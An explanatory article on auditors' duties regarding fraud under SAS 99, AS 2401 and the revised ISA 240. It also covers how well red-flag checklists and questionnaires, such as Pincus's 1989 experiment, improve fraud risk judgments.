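# Fraud risk checklists in auditing: what the standards require and how well auditors use red flags

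## What an audit promises about fraud, and what a red flag is

Investors and lenders act on the accounts that companies publish, and an audit is a check of those accounts by an outside accounting firm. Because some managers falsify their accounts, standard-setters require auditors to consider that possibility on every audit and publish lists of warning signs, called red flags, to help them. Accounting firms have built checklists and scoring forms from these lists. Since the 1980s, researchers have tested whether auditors who use these tools judge fraud risk better than those who don't, and whether better judgment leads to a better audit.

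### What the auditor undertakes to do

A company's financial statements show what it owns and owes, what it earned in the year, and where its cash came from and went. The company's managers prepare the statements, and the auditor gathers evidence and gives a written opinion on whether they present the company's position fairly. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of listed companies. Its general auditing standard, *AS 1000*, requires the auditor to be independent of the company and to obtain "reasonable assurance" that the statements are free of material misstatement, whether caused by error or fraud. Reasonable assurance is a high level of assurance but not certainty, and the PCAOB attaches no percentage to it.

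A material misstatement is an error or falsehood large enough to affect the decisions of people who rely on the accounts, but whether it is large enough depends on more than its size. Some companies and auditors used to treat anything under 5% as too small to matter. *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), from the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American securities markets, describes a company whose misstatements together inflated its profit by 4%. Its managers and auditor had let them stand because no item was off by more than 5%. The staff accepted the 5% rule only as a first step, because a small misstatement can turn a loss into a profit, hide a missed forecast or trigger a bonus. If analysts expect $1.00 a share and the company earned 98 cents, overstating profit by about 2% is enough to hide the miss. The staff also treated a manager's intention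 as evidence that a misstatement is material, because someone who misstates profit on purpose presumably expects investors to care about the difference.

### Fraud, error and theft

Error and fraud can leave the same wrong number in the accounts. *AS 2401*, the PCAOB's fraud standard, distinguishes them by intent and defines fraud as an intentional act that results in a material misstatement. A clerk who books a January sale in December by mistake has made an error. A sales director who tells the clerk to do it to meet the year's target has committed fraud if the amount is material. The auditor sees the wrong date in both cases and can only infer the reason. The PCAOB acknowledges that an audit is not designed to determine intent, and auditors do not decide whether fraud has legally occurred.

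The PCAOB distinguishes two types of fraud. Fraudulent financial reporting is meant to deceive readers of the accounts, as when managers invent sales or leave out a debt. Misappropriation of assets is theft from the company, and any false records are made to hide it. Theft concerns the auditor only when it makes the accounts materially wrong. Fraudulent reporting often involves management override, in which managers bypass controls that otherwise appear to work.

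Concealment makes either type of fraud harder to catch than a mistake. An auditor who traces recorded sales to shipping documents will catch a sale that a clerk entered twice, but not one that a manager invented and supported with a forged shipping document. Auditors rarely authenticate documents and have no special training in it, and a customer who is part of the scheme can confirm a false balance. For these reasons, the PCAOB accepts that even a properly planned and performed audit may miss a material fraud.

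Auditors can rely too heavily on that concession. SEC accounting staff, in *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection* (2022), called it "deeply concerning" when auditors start from the limits of their responsibility rather than from what they must do, because this may make them less skeptical. The concession and the criticism are compatible because auditors do not guarantee that they will find fraud, but do promise to plan and carry out the audit to have a high chance of finding any that matters to investors.

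### Red flags, the fraud triangle and checklists

A red flag, which auditing standards call a fraud risk factor, is an event or condition that suggests a motive, an opportunity or an excuse for fraud. Typical examples are bonuses that depend on an aggressive profit target, a chief executive whom nobody on the board can restrain, and a history of securities violations. Under the PCAOB's risk assessment standard, *AS 2110*, these factors do not necessarily indicate fraud, though they are often present where fraud exists. An auditor may conclude that a fraud risk exists from a motive, an opportunity or an excuse alone, and the company may still be honest.

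Auditors also find signs of another sort during testing, and people often call these red flags too. A list in the PCAOB's *AS 2810*, on evaluating audit results, includes documents that someone appears to have altered, vague or implausible answers, and managers who deny access to records. These are closer to evidence of a fraud in progress than a bonus scheme is, which an auditor can know about before examining the accounts. Even so, they often have innocent explanations. A contract may be missing, for example, because someone lost it.

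The grouping into incentive or pressure, opportunity, and attitude or rationalization is called the fraud triangle, and it grew out of the criminologist Donald Cressey's work on embezzlers. For *Application and Verification of the Differential Association Theory* (1952), Cressey drew on interviews with about 125 prisoners who had violated a position of financial trust. He held that they took the money only after finding a way to describe the act, such as "borrowing", that let them still think of themselves as honest. Tickner and Button (2021) point out in *Deconstructing the origins of Cressey's Fraud Triangle* that he never used the phrase "fraud triangle". Klenowski and Copes (2013) repeated the exercise with 25 federal prisoners in *Looking Back at Other People's Money*. Cressey's account of the excuses held up well, but about half of the men mentioned no secret financial problem, which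 was his version of pressure.

A risk checklist is a form on which the auditor marks listed fraud risk factors as present or absent. It is one kind of decision aid, a tool that structures a judgment. Other kinds include scoring formulas, which turn the marks into a number, and sets of prompts that take the auditor through questions in order. A bare list gives the factors no weights, so two auditors can tick the same boxes and reach different views of the client. The PCAOB cautions that the order of its example risk factors does not reflect their importance or frequency, and that auditors may need to consider other factors.

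### How much a flag tells the auditor

Red flags often accompany fraud, but an auditor also needs to know how often the same flags appear at honest companies. Cressey's interviews could not provide that information, because everyone he spoke to had committed the crime.

Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of an accounting firm's clients commit fraud, and that a red flag appears at 60% of the fraudulent clients and 30% of the honest ones. Among 10,000 clients, 200 are fraudulent and 9,800 are honest. The flag appears at 120 of the fraudulent clients and 2,940 of the honest ones, so 120 of the 3,060 flagged clients, or 3.9%, are fraudulent. The flag roughly doubles the probability of fraud, but about 96% of flagged clients are still honest.

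A second flag with the same frequencies doubles the odds again, provided that the two are independent. Independence here means that among fraudulent clients, and separately among honest ones, the presence of one flag makes the other no more likely. With $n$ such flags present, the odds of fraud are

$$\frac{2}{98} \times \left(\frac{0.6}{0.3}\right)^n$$

which gives the following.

| Flags present | Fraudulent clients | Honest clients | Probability of fraud |
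|---|---|---|---|
| None checked | 200 | 9,800 | 2% |
| 1 | 120 | 2,940 | 3.9% |
| 2 | 72 | 882 | 7.5% |
| 5 | about 16 | about 24 | about 40% |

Even with all five flags present, the client is more likely honest than not. An auditor who waited for all five before acting would also miss about 184 of the 200 frauds.

The table assumes that the auditor looked for those flags and no others. If a checklist has five items and the auditor ticks two, the three unticked items are also evidence, because each flag is absent in 40% of fraudulent clients and 70% of honest ones. Two flags present and three absent multiply the odds of fraud by about 0.75, so the probability falls to 1.5%, slightly below where it started. Almost every client will have a few flags on a long checklist, and finding only a few may be mildly reassuring.

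Real flags also overlap. Three of the PCAOB's examples are operating losses that threaten bankruptcy, recurring negative cash flow, and a marginal ability to meet debt covenants (the conditions a lender attaches to a loan). A company in financial trouble tends to have all three, whether or not its managers falsify anything. Suppose each flag taken alone still appears at 60% of fraudulent clients and 30% of honest ones, but once the earlier flags are present, the next appears at 80% and 60%. Each extra flag then multiplies the odds of fraud by 1.33 instead of 2. Two flags raise the probability to 5.2% instead of 7.5%, and five raise it to about 11% instead of 40%. In the extreme case, where all five flags describe the same condition, the probability stays at 3.9%, the same as with one flag.

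Two flags together could in principle be stronger evidence of fraud than the same flags counted separately, if the combination were common at fraudulent companies and rare at honest ones. But symptoms of financial distress often occur together at honest companies too. Flags from different corners of the fraud triangle, such as a bonus scheme and a weak board, probably overlap less than several symptoms of the same bad year, but a raw count of ticks gives them all equal weight.

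### Four steps, and what the studies measure

A red flag changes the probability of fraud only slightly, so its value depends mostly on what the auditor does next. For example, managers at an electronics distributor might earn a bonus only if profit reaches a target.

1. The auditor identifies a risk. The bonus is a motive, and overstating the goods left in the warehouse at year end would raise profit, because it lowers the recorded cost of the goods sold.
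2. The auditor assesses the risk, judging how likely a material misstatement through fraud is and where it would sit. This is the fraud risk assessment. Here it might come out high for inventory at two outlying warehouses.
3. The auditor changes the tests in response. The firm's standard audit program, a prewritten list of tests for use on many clients, might call for a count at the main warehouse on a date agreed in advance. The auditor instead arrives unannounced at the outlying ones, opens boxes and checks that the stacks are not hollow.
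4. The auditor judges what the tests turn up. One stack is hollow, and the warehouse manager has an explanation. The auditor has to decide whether to believe it, how much further to look, and whether the original assessment was too low.

The PCAOB's *Fraud Risk Resources*, an overview of the auditor's duties, follows the same order, from risk assessment to response to evaluation of results. If evidence contradicts the first assessment, the auditor must revise it and modify the tests.

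An auditor can miss a fraud at any of the four steps. If the auditor handled each step correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, they would get all four right about 41% of the time. A checklist that made the first step perfect would raise that only to about 51%.

Researchers can measure the first three steps by giving auditors a written case, then counting the risks each auditor lists, recording the rating, or looking at which tests the auditor would add. Frauds found are much harder to count. If 2% of clients commit fraud, a researcher who follows 500 audits can expect ten frauds, and will learn only of those that somebody uncovers, so very few studies use frauds found as their outcome. Reviews of the field also lean toward the first three steps. *Review and Model of Auditor Judgments in Fraud-Related Planning Tasks* (2010) is about planning. The American Accounting Association's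 *Recent Research on the Identification, Assessment, and Response to Fraud Risks*, which summarizes work from 2017 to 2023, names only these three steps in its title.

"Improves detection" therefore needs a careful reading. *Auditor identification of fraud risk factors and their impact*, a study of audits under SAS 82, the American fraud standard of the late 1990s, is a typical third-step result. It found that the number and type of fraud risks a team documented were related to its decisions about staffing, the extent of testing, and adding or deleting procedures. This is useful evidence, because a team could easily fill in the form and change nothing. But the study doesn't show whether the new procedures would have detected fraud. More of the same testing may not, because a test that works well on errors can fail against fraud. Simon's doctoral dissertation, *The Effect of an Intentional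 Strategy and Forming Expectations on Auditors' Identification*, raised the same doubt one step earlier: auditors who identify the right risks may still be unable to pick procedures that target them.

Higher risk ratings are also a poor measure of whether a tool helps auditors detect fraud. A tool that makes auditors rate every client as riskier will look successful in any experiment whose only case is a fraud. A useful tool raises the ratings of fraudulent clients more than those of honest ones, so an experiment needs both kinds of client.

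A rating can also do harm later in the audit. *Fraud risk assessments and auditors’ professional skepticism* reports an experiment on how a rating made during planning affects auditors' skepticism, their questioning and critical attitude to evidence, during testing. Auditors led to expect a low risk of fraud were less skeptical than auditors given no information about the risk. Those led to expect a moderate or high risk were more skeptical overall, but among senior auditors a high rating made no difference. An auditor who wrongly rates a fraudulent client as low risk may therefore examine it less critically than one who never rated it.

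## What SAS 99 and ISA 240 require

### From SAS 82 to the current American rules

American auditors have had to assess fraud risk separately since 1997, when the Auditing Standards Board of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) issued Statement on Auditing Standards No. 82 (SAS 82). Auditors already had to plan their work with deliberate misstatements in mind. SAS 82 also required them to document the risk factors they found and how they responded. The board gave examples of risk factors related to management's character and influence, industry conditions, and the company's operations and finances, with a separate set for theft.

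SAS 99 replaced SAS 82 for audits of periods beginning on or after December 15, 2002. The board regrouped the example risk factors under the fraud triangle and made them less central. Risk factors became one of four sources of information about fraud, along with interviews, a comparison of the company's figures with the auditor's expectations, and whatever else the firm knew, for instance from deciding whether to accept the client.

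The American rules split after Congress created the PCAOB in 2002. The PCAOB adopted the profession's existing standards, including SAS 99, for audits of listed companies. In 2010 it moved the material on finding and assessing fraud risks into its general risk assessment standards. The team discussion and the interviews are now in AS 2110, while the definition of fraud, the responses to fraud risks and the list of risk factors remain in the fraud standard, now numbered AS 2401. The AICPA continued to set standards for audits of private companies, charities and other unlisted organizations, and reissued its version of the fraud standard as AU-C 240.

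### SAS 99, step by step

SAS 99, in the original text archived by the PCAOB, required the audit team to begin its work on fraud with an exchange of ideas, or "brainstorming", that included the auditor with final responsibility for the audit. The team had to consider how and where managers could falsify the accounts, how they would hide it, and how someone could steal the company's assets. Members had to set aside any belief that the managers were honest. They also had to discuss management override and how they might respond to the risks they identified. The standard called for key members of the team to attend and otherwise let the auditor decide whom to include. It also mentioned holding separate meetings for separate locations and including a computer specialist.

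The auditor also had to ask managers whether they knew of any actual, suspected or alleged fraud, where they thought the company was exposed, and what they did to prevent fraud. The auditor put related questions to the audit committee (the directors who oversee the accounts), internal auditors, and other staff of the auditor's choosing, such as people who process complex transactions and the company's own lawyers. The board required this because fraud often comes to light when somebody answers a question. A shipping clerk who would never telephone the auditors might mention, if asked, that a large order left on December 30 and came back in January. Managers' answers deserve more caution, since managers are often best placed to commit the fraud. When answers conflicted, the auditor had to get more evidence.

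SAS 99 also required auditors to perform analytical procedures on revenue, comparing recorded figures with what they should plausibly be. One of the board's examples compares recorded sales with production capacity. If a factory can make 120,000 pumps a year and the accounts show sales of 150,000, the company has run down its stock, bought pumps from someone else, or recorded sales that never happened. Another example is customer returns around the year end. Many returns in January may mean that the company had privately promised to take the goods back, in which case it should not have recorded the sales in December. The board warned that these comparisons give only a broad first indication, because they usually use company-wide totals.

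The auditor considered all this together with the risk factors to identify specific risks. For each risk, the auditor had to consider whether it involved false reporting or theft, how large and how likely the misstatement was, and how much of the accounts it could affect. Early shipments, for example, affect one account and one claim about it, that the sales belong to this year. Auditors call such claims assertions. A chief executive who bullies the accounting staff puts every figure in doubt, so no single test can address that risk.

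The auditor then checked whether the company had suitably designed its controls against each risk and put them into operation, and took the answer into account when assessing the risk.

The same responses to fraud risk appear in the PCAOB's *Consideration of Fraud in a Financial Statement Audit*, the version of SAS 99 that applied to listed companies until the end of 2016, and in AS 2401. They change the nature, timing or extent of the tests. An auditor worried about false sales could telephone major customers as well as writing to them, ask them to confirm that no side agreement exists, watch shipments at the loading dock on the last day of the year, or compare profit margins by month and site. Near the end of the audit, the team had to review its assessment of fraud risk in light of the test results.

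### The printed examples

An appendix lists the example risk factors separately for falsified accounts and theft, and groups each set by the three conditions of the fraud triangle. These are some of the entries, with the number in each group. The counts treat every lowest-level item as one entry and follow the PCAOB's text, including its 2014 changes.

| Condition | Falsified accounts | Theft |
|---|---|---|
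| Incentive or pressure | Growth or profit unusual for the industry; managers' personal guarantees of company debts (15 entries) | Expected layoffs; pay or promotions that disappoint staff (4 entries) |
| Opportunity | Large estimates that are hard to check; tax-haven bank accounts with no clear business reason (17 entries) | Small, valuable or easily sold goods, such as diamonds or computer chips; no compulsory vacations for staff in key control jobs (15 entries) |
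| Attitude or rationalization | Repeated attempts to defend doubtful accounting as immaterial; domineering treatment of the auditor (12 entries) | Disregard for controls; changes in behavior or lifestyle (4 entries) |

Compulsory vacations matter because many thefts need daily attention to stay hidden, and a stand-in may notice discrepancies in the records. The list also treats frequent disputes with the auditor, impossible deadlines, and limits on whom the auditor may talk to as signs of a bad attitude at the client.

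Attitude is the weakest part of SAS 99's list of fraud risk factors because it is hard to observe. The standard states that attitudes behind false reporting "may not be susceptible to observation by the auditor", and that those behind theft generally are not. The attitude entries therefore describe outward behavior, from which the auditor has to guess at a state of mind. Auditors have to consider information about attitudes only if they become aware of it.

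### Why the standard resists use as a checklist

Under SAS 99, ticking off the entries in the appendix is not enough, although the appendix looks like a checklist when read alone. The board called the entries "only examples" and noted that some matter more or less depending on a company's size or ownership.

SAS 99 already let auditors identify a fraud risk from a single condition, such as a loan that the company will default on if profit falls below a certain level. Auditors who don't see a condition can't conclude that it is absent, especially if it is an attitude, which the board called "difficult at best" to observe.

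A form records every "no" the same way, but some are much stronger evidence against fraud than others. Suppose that auditors notice a certain attitude at 5% of fraudulent clients and 2% of honest ones, because most people who have it keep it to themselves. Not noticing it multiplies the odds of fraud by 0.95/0.98, or about 0.97, so a "no" is almost no evidence. If auditors see another flag at 60% of fraudulent clients and 30% of honest ones, not seeing it multiplies the odds by 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57, so a "no" is reassuring.

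Two risks do not depend on the list. Under SAS 99, auditors were ordinarily expected to presume a risk of fraud in revenue, because false accounts often overstate it, and an auditor who decided otherwise had to record why. Auditors also had to address the risk of managers overriding controls, even if they found no specific fraud risk, because managers can do this in unpredictable ways.

The work on management override has three parts, all still in AS 2401. First, the auditor has to select journal entries, the records that change the balances in a company's books, and examine the support for them. Routine sales and payments generate most entries, but a manager who needs another $2 million of profit may be able to get it with one manual entry. According to the standard, a false entry is typically posted to a seldom-used account at the end of the period, by someone who doesn't normally make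 entries, with little explanation or in a round number. This description works as a short checklist, which managers can also read. The board cautioned that false entries may also be posted to other accounts and at other times of the year.

Both standards require the auditor to compare last year's accounting estimates with what happened. If the company allowed $1 million for customers who wouldn't pay and then lost $3 million, that may be bad luck. If its estimates for warranties and unsold stock were also wrong, and every error raised profit, the auditor has evidence of bias to consider in this year's audit.

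The third part requires the auditor to judge whether large transactions outside the normal course of business have a sensible business purpose. The PCAOB expanded this requirement in 2014. Auditors working under its standards must now read the underlying documents, check that the company authorized the deal under its own rules, and consider whether the other party could afford it. Warning signs include a deal signed just before the year end and unwound just after, and a deal that brings the company up to a financial target.

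### How firms turned the examples into forms

The PCAOB requires auditors to document the team discussion, the work done to find fraud risks, the risks identified, the tests performed in response, and the results. It does not require a risk checklist or a mark against each of the 67 examples in the appendix.

Firms had practical reasons for wanting a form. SAS 82 called for a record of the fraud risk factors found, and a completed checklist is an easy way to show that someone looked for them. With a checklist, junior and veteran auditors answer the same questions, and a partner can review many clients in one layout. Firms tend to keep their audit manuals private, so it is hard to trace how any particular form was drafted, but the basic layout is simple. Each example risk factor becomes a row with a space for yes or no and another for comments, and the form often ends with an overall rating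 such as low, moderate or high.

Turning the examples into a yes-or-no checklist settles several questions that the board had left open, including where an entry begins and ends. The first example of pressure is heavy competition or a saturated market "accompanied by declining margins". An auditor whose client has strong competitors but healthy margins should answer no, but one who is working quickly may stop reading at "competition" and answer yes. Many other entries depend on words such as "excessive", "significant" and "ineffective", and a yes-or-no answer makes these judgments look more definite than they are.

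Another question is how to count the flags. Managers who promise analysts more profit than the company can deliver may get a tick under "pressure", because their press releases have raised expectations, and another under "attitude", because they habitually commit to unrealistic forecasts. This is an extreme case of overlap, in which one behavior produces two ticks. Opportunity supplies 32 of the 67 entries, partly because the board split weak controls over theft into eleven separate items. A firm that bases its rating on the number of ticks would give opportunity nearly half the weight without anyone having decided that it should.

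A form built only from the appendix also lacks rows for the presumed fraud risk in revenue recognition and the required procedures on management override, so an auditor could answer "no" to every question and still have to address both. Firms can fix most of these faults by adding blank rows for unlisted factors, a "could not observe" column, and a column naming the account and test that each "yes" leads to. These additions make the form longer, and the auditor still has to think of the unlisted factors.

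### The revision of ISA 240

Outside the United States, many countries adopt or adapt the standards of the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). Its fraud standard, ISA 240, has the same main parts as SAS 99: a team discussion, risk factors grouped by the fraud triangle, a presumption of fraud risk in revenue recognition, and tests for management override of controls. The IAASB decided to revise ISA 240 after corporate failures and well-known frauds weakened confidence in financial reporting.

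The IAASB began gathering views in early 2020, published a draft in February 2024 and received 89 responses. All 16 members voted for the final text in March 2025, according to the IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2025), a staff account of the comments and the board's responses. The revised standard applies to periods beginning on or after December 15, 2026 (IAASB, 2025). If a company's financial year is the calendar year, its first audit under the standard will cover 2027, and the auditor's report will normally appear in 2028.

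The revised ISA 240 keeps the same definition of fraud and the same level of assurance, though Julie Corden, who chaired the task force, called it "a practical and meaningful shift" (IAASB, 2025). Some respondents wanted the board to state that auditors are not responsible for detecting fraud. The board refused because auditors must obtain reasonable assurance that the accounts are free of material fraud, which makes them responsible for trying to detect it. It also separated its description of the auditor's duties from its account of what audits cannot do, so that readers would not take the limits as an excuse. It turned down requests to add more limits, such as the auditor's lack of power to seize documents or interrogate people.

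Much of the change in the IAASB's *ISA 240 (Revised)* (2025) concerns how auditors look for risk. Auditors already follow a general standard, ISA 315, to learn how a company works and where its accounts might be wrong. The revised fraud standard adds questions about fraud at each stage of that work, an approach the board calls a "fraud lens" in its accompanying summary. For example, while learning how the company records its transactions, the auditor must also learn how it initiates, processes and corrects journal entries and other adjustments. Respondents to the draft complained that it repeated parts of ISA 315, sometimes in slightly different words, so auditors might do the same work twice or wonder whether a new phrase meant a new duty. The board compared the two texts and cut some of the repetition. It maintains that fraud does not need a separate risk assessment, which makes a stand-alone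 fraud checklist an awkward fit.

The IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025) also requires auditors to understand any whistleblowing program through which staff can report fraud, including how managers deal with the reports. Supporters of a requirement argued that such programs play an important part in uncovering fraud. Opponents feared that auditors would wrongly treat the lack of a program as a weak control. As a compromise, the board applied the requirement only to companies that have a program.

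The team discussion must now cover more topics. The team must talk about the company's culture, the types of revenue most open to fraud, how managers could override controls, any known or suspected fraud in this year or earlier ones, and theft by outsiders as well as staff. Some respondents wanted the partner to decide formally whether the team should meet again later in the audit. The board put this in its guidance instead of making it a requirement, because it thought a requirement might imply that every audit needs several meetings.

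Some respondents thought the draft still dwelt too much on how an auditor could set aside the presumption of fraud risk in revenue, while others thought it too strict for small companies and public bodies. The board kept the presumption, and auditors can still rebut it. They must now work out which types of revenue, or which claims about it, carry the risk. Respondents also described auditors who limit their work on revenue fraud to checking manual journal entries and whether sales are recorded in the right year. The board treated that as poor performance under a requirement that was already clear.

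Auditors must also obtain evidence that the set of journal entries they receive is complete, because a manager could leave false ones out of the file. They must build some unpredictability into their responses to fraud risk, though how much is a matter of judgment.

### Alertness, forged documents and suspicion

The draft required auditors to stay alert throughout the audit to signs of fraud. Some respondents asked the board to extend this duty to fraud risk factors, so that an auditor who learned of a new bonus scheme in the last week would still have to consider the risk it created. Others wanted to limit the duty to fraud that could materially affect the accounts. The board accepted the first request and rejected the second, reasoning that an auditor cannot tell whether a suspected fraud is material before looking into it.

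Large companies may receive many allegations, some without substance, and respondents doubted that auditors could put every one through the full procedure. The final text lets auditors stop once they understand a matter well enough to judge it "clearly inconsequential".

The sharpest disagreement was over the board's deletion of a sentence in the old ISA 240 that allowed auditors to accept records and documents as genuine unless they had reason to believe otherwise. The board kept the next sentence, which requires auditors to investigate further when something suggests that a document is not authentic. Accounting firms and professional bodies called the deleted principle foundational and warned that people could read the deletion, together with the new guidance, as a wider duty to check whether documents are genuine. Regulators generally supported the deletion and wanted the board to go further,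 because the same idea also appears in ISA 200, the standard on the auditor's overall objectives.

The board compromised by confirming the deletion from ISA 240 but adding that auditors need not design tests to look for forgeries. It left the sentence in ISA 200 for a different project team to consider. An auditor who sees nothing odd about an invoice can therefore still rely on it much as before. The change matters more for an auditor who does see something odd, because the paragraph of ISA 240 that requires investigation no longer also permits trusting the document.

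The board also removed references to the auditor's past experience of managers' honesty. Some respondents wanted them back, arguing that the references told auditors to disregard their earlier impressions. The board thought that any mention of the past distracted from the current audit, and it wanted auditors to approach each audit with a "fresh pair of eyes". The PCAOB, by contrast, still tells auditors in AS 2401 to keep the possibility of fraud in mind whatever their past experience with a company. It now adds that they should avoid assuming that management is either honest or dishonest, whereas SAS 99 warned only against relying on a belief in honesty.

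Some respondents asked the IAASB to go beyond neutrality by introducing a "suspicious mindset" and verbs such as "challenge" and "question", to draw more skepticism out of auditors. The IAASB declined both because it did not want to blur the line between an ordinary audit and a forensic one, in which investigators pursue a particular suspicion. The base rate of fraud gives some support to that position. If 2% of clients commit fraud, an auditor who starts out suspicious is wrong about 98 clients in 100, and honest staff may volunteer less to somebody who treats them as suspects. The counterargument is that auditors find it hard to stay neutral when the client's managers are helpful and they have worked together for years, so a rule that aims at suspicion might bring such auditors only as far as neutral.

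The final text also adds a "stand-back" requirement. Before finishing, the auditor must evaluate whether the fraud risk assessments still hold and whether the evidence is sufficient. The draft left this out because other standards already contain similar reviews and respondents had complained that there were too many. Those who wanted one for fraud argued that it would help auditors stay alert to late evidence. The board added the requirement after another of its teams worked out when a separate stand-back is justified, for example when a matter affects the accounts as a whole. At this stage, the auditor should revisit documents such as a checklist filled in during planning.

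### What the auditor's report will tell investors

In their published reports on publicly traded companies, auditors working under international standards already describe "key audit matters", the most significant issues in that year's audit. The revised ISA 240 requires them to consider fraud-related matters when choosing these issues, and to make the link to fraud clear in the subheading of any fraud-related matter they include.

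The draft would also have made auditors state when they had no such matter to report. Respondents objected that readers might take the statement as a promise that the company was free of fraud, which is more than reasonable assurance can support. The board dropped the requirement, also fearing that some auditors would add an uninformative paragraph about fraud to avoid making the statement.

Practitioners had warned about boilerplate in general, and the board answered that practitioners themselves could prevent it. The board still took the risk seriously. The Netherlands already requires auditors to write about fraud in their reports, and some of those reports contain stock language. The board therefore deleted a sentence from the draft that might have suggested that revenue and management override always belong among the key audit matters. Respondents also objected to the subheading because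 few key audit matters concern fraud alone, and the label would give those that do more prominence than others. The board kept the subheading so that investors can find the fraud-related matters.

Practitioners generally thought that the existing standard on key audit matters covered the subject, or that any new rule belonged there. Regulators mostly wanted the rules in ISA 240, and the board kept them there.

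### Adoption, and where the American boards stand

The Malaysian Institute of Accountants published its *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* in September 2025. Australia's standard-setter, the AUASB, has issued a version consistent with the international text, with amendments where it saw compelling local reasons. Britain's Financial Reporting Council published its new edition of *ISA (UK) 240* in April 2026, and it applies from the same date as the international standard.

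The AICPA then revised its own standard, which covers audits of American companies outside the PCAOB's jurisdiction. Its task force spent more than three years on the project and, according to the AICPA, considered alignment with the international revision where appropriate. *AICPA Auditing Board OKs New Standard Clarifying Auditors' Role in Detecting Fraud* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the Auditing Standards Board approved the new standard, SAS 151, on August 20, 2026. It will replace AU-C 240 for periods ending on or after December 15, 2028, though firms may use it earlier. SAS 151 adds the fraud lens, the whistleblower requirement and further duties for auditors who find or suspect fraud. It keeps the revenue presumption and, like the international standard, requires auditors to decide which types of revenue carry the risk. A private American company with a calendar year will normally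 have its first audit under SAS 151 for 2028, a year later than a comparable company under the international standard.

AS 2401 remains in force for listed American companies, so their auditors still work from a list of risk factors that the AICPA drew up in 2002 and the PCAOB has since amended. In June 2026 the PCAOB asked the public for the first time what its standard-setting priorities should be. Thomson Reuters reported that the projects it listed included a possible revision of AS 2401, which had been on its agenda before. The regulator was considering how to fit auditors' duties on intentional misstatement more closely to the rest of their risk work. In August the Center for Audit Quality, which represents firms that audit public companies, asked the PCAOB to give priority to projects on fraud and on clients' breaches of law (*Comment Letter to the PCAOB on Standard Setting*, 2026).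 The PCAOB updated its agendas around the start of October (Bramwell, 2026, *PCAOB Updates Agendas for Standard Setting, Research, Rulemaking*).

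## The red-flags questionnaire of 1989 and later scoring aids

### Lists built from known frauds

Accounting firms were writing about the warning signs of fraud long before SAS 82 made auditors document them. *Measurement and Combination of Red Flags*, a paper on how to score such signs, cites material from Touche Ross in 1974 and Coopers & Lybrand in 1977. Another large firm, Peat, Marwick, Mitchell & Co., paid for a project that produced one of the fullest early lists. Albrecht and Romney (1980), in *Auditing Implications Derived from a Review of Cases and Articles*, describe how their team compiled it. The researchers reviewed more than 1,500 books, articles and papers, interviewed perpetrators and victims of fraud, and noted every condition that seemed to go with fraud. They then checked these conditions against 72 past cases and kept those that appeared in at least one.

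The published list has 78 entries. Many, such as deals with related parties and a squeeze on profits, would fit easily into SAS 99. Others, including excessive gambling, affairs and being "a highly computerized firm", would not. Albrecht and Romney expected most auditors to be reluctant to ask managers about gambling and sex, and advised them to use a flag only when it seemed worth the cost.

A threshold of one case out of 72 is easy to meet. A condition present in 2% of frauds and 30% of honest companies would meet it about three times in four, even though it would be a sign of honesty. The team had no honest companies for comparison, and Albrecht and Romney acknowledged that nobody had yet assessed how well the flags predicted fraud. They were working on a statistical method to identify the best predictors.

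In a comparison, managers in prison for fraud or embezzlement differed sharply from other property offenders and were much more like college students. Auditors therefore had no criminal type to watch for, and 70 of the 78 entries describe pressures and opportunities instead of character.

### Pincus's experiment

In 1989, Karen Pincus tested whether a red-flags questionnaire improves an auditor's judgment. Senior auditors assessed the risk of fraud from written case material, some with the questionnaire and some without. She used both a fraud case and a no-fraud case.

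Hayes (2006), in *An Examination of the Factors That Influence an Auditor's Decision*, reports that auditors who used the questionnaire gathered information more completely than non-users and varied less in how many red flags they identified. But the questionnaire did not improve their risk ratings. According to Wood, in *The impact of decision aid use on the dilution effect*, it made no significant difference on the no-fraud case, and on the fraud case its users rated the risk lower than non-users did, so non-users distinguished more sharply between the two companies.

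How strongly this result counts against the questionnaire depends on the fraud case. If the fraudulent company showed few of the listed flags, a lower rating was a reasonable response to the evidence, even though it was wrong. With only one fraud case, the experiment can't show whether the questionnaire was poor or the fraud was unusual. But it is strong evidence against assuming that a more thorough search leads to a better rating.

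### Why thorough auditors might judge worse

Wood reports two guesses by Pincus. Users may have considered fewer relevant facts, or they may have considered a balanced mix of good, neutral and bad signs while non-users concentrated on the bad ones. The first guess is hard to reconcile with the finding that users were more thorough, but they may have been thorough only about the items on the list. An auditor filling in the form may pass over a warehouse lease that makes no commercial sense because no item covers it. Asare and Wright returned to this concern in their 2004 experiment.

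Equal weighting may be another problem. A yes-or-no form counts "managers have lied to the auditor" and "the company is vulnerable to interest rates" as one tick each, though hardly any auditor thinks they are equally serious. Moyes (2007), in *The Differences In Perceived Level Of Fraud-Detecting Effectiveness*, describes a 1986 survey in which audit partners thought only about a third of the flags were significant predictors, and a 1996 survey in which auditors ranked a dishonest client as the most important sign among management's attitudes. These are the opinions of people who rarely encounter fraud, and they differ. Eilifsen, Kochetova and Messier (2017), in *Mitigating the Dilution Effect in Auditors' Judgments Using a Frequency Response Mode*, had seven experienced audit managers in Norway classify 41 conditions, some of them signs of good management. The managers unanimously classified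 only five as pointing to fraud.

The form also gives the auditor no help in combining the answers. Tseng and Chang (2006), in *Effects Of A Decision Aid For The Assessment Of Fraudulent Financial Reporting*, think this probably explains Pincus's result. Thoroughness makes the problem worse, because an auditor who has recorded four flags as present and 15 as absent has more to combine than one who remembers two alarming facts.

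Suppose that auditors combine signs by averaging them, with each bad sign scoring 8 on a ten-point scale of suspicion and each reassuring one scoring 3. An auditor without the questionnaire who notices four bad signs and three reassuring ones averages about 5.9. An auditor who uses it and records the same four bad signs and 15 reassuring answers averages about 4.1. Averaging is a mistake here because a "no" answer lowers the average even when it is almost worthless as evidence.

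### Irrelevant facts and the dilution effect

This error is an example of what psychologists call the dilution effect, in which irrelevant information weakens the influence of relevant information on a judgment. If a company whose managers are under heavy pressure to meet a target has also cut one of its 11 paid holidays, the cut should not change an auditor's rating of fraud risk. In several experiments, beginning with Hackenbrack's in 1992, auditors gave less extreme ratings when they also read irrelevant facts like this one.

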